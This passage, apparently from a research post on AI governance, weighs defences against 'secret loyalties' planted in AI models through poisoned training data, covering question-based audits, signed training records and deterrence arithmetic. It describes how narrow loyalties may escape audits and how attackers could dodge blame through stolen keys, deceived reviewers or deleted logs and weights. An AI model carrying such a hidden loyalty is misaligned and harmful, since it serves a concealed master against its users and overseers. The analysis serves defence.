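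Forethought also says that audits based only on questioning could probably catch a secret loyalty today. Lamerton and Roger's results are evidence against this claim for narrow loyalties. The claim is more plausible for a loyalty that influences every conversation, because auditors would have many more chances to see it.

The case for Plan A is persuasive when the attacker is an intruder or a lone employee and the company wants the auditors to succeed. If the chief executive ordered the loyalty, the company may choose auditors who won't find it, or withhold the records they need. Outside auditors with their own access to the data and weights would have a much better chance of finding it.

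### Deterrence and blame

Signed records can also discourage attackers by making them easier to identify. The logs that Banerjee and Aarne recommend might show which engineer submitted a poisoned batch of data. The company could then revoke that engineer's access, which would make a second attempt harder.

Signed records help assign blame only after someone notices a problem. Suppose the chance that anyone discovers a hidden loyalty is 5%, and that signed records raise the chance of then tracing it to the right person from 20% to 90%. The attacker's chance of being identified rises from 1% to 4.5%. That is a large relative increase, but a determined attacker might still accept the risk. Better audits would make the same records a stronger deterrent. If auditors had a 50% chance of discovering the loyalty, the attacker's chance of being identified would be 45%.

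Investigators can blame the wrong person. The signature on a poisoned dataset may lead them to a reviewer whom the attacker deceived, or to an employee whose key the attacker stole. Even correctly identifying the attacker may not deter a foreign government, because prosecutors may be unable to prosecute its agents.

Signatures may be more useful for their effect on officers inside the company. If the chief executive asks an officer to approve a secretly loyal model, the officer knows that the signature may still identify them years later, after the executive has left. This gives the officer a reason to refuse, or at least to ask what the model was trained to do. That reason is much weaker if the company can delete the log and the weights before anyone outside examines them.
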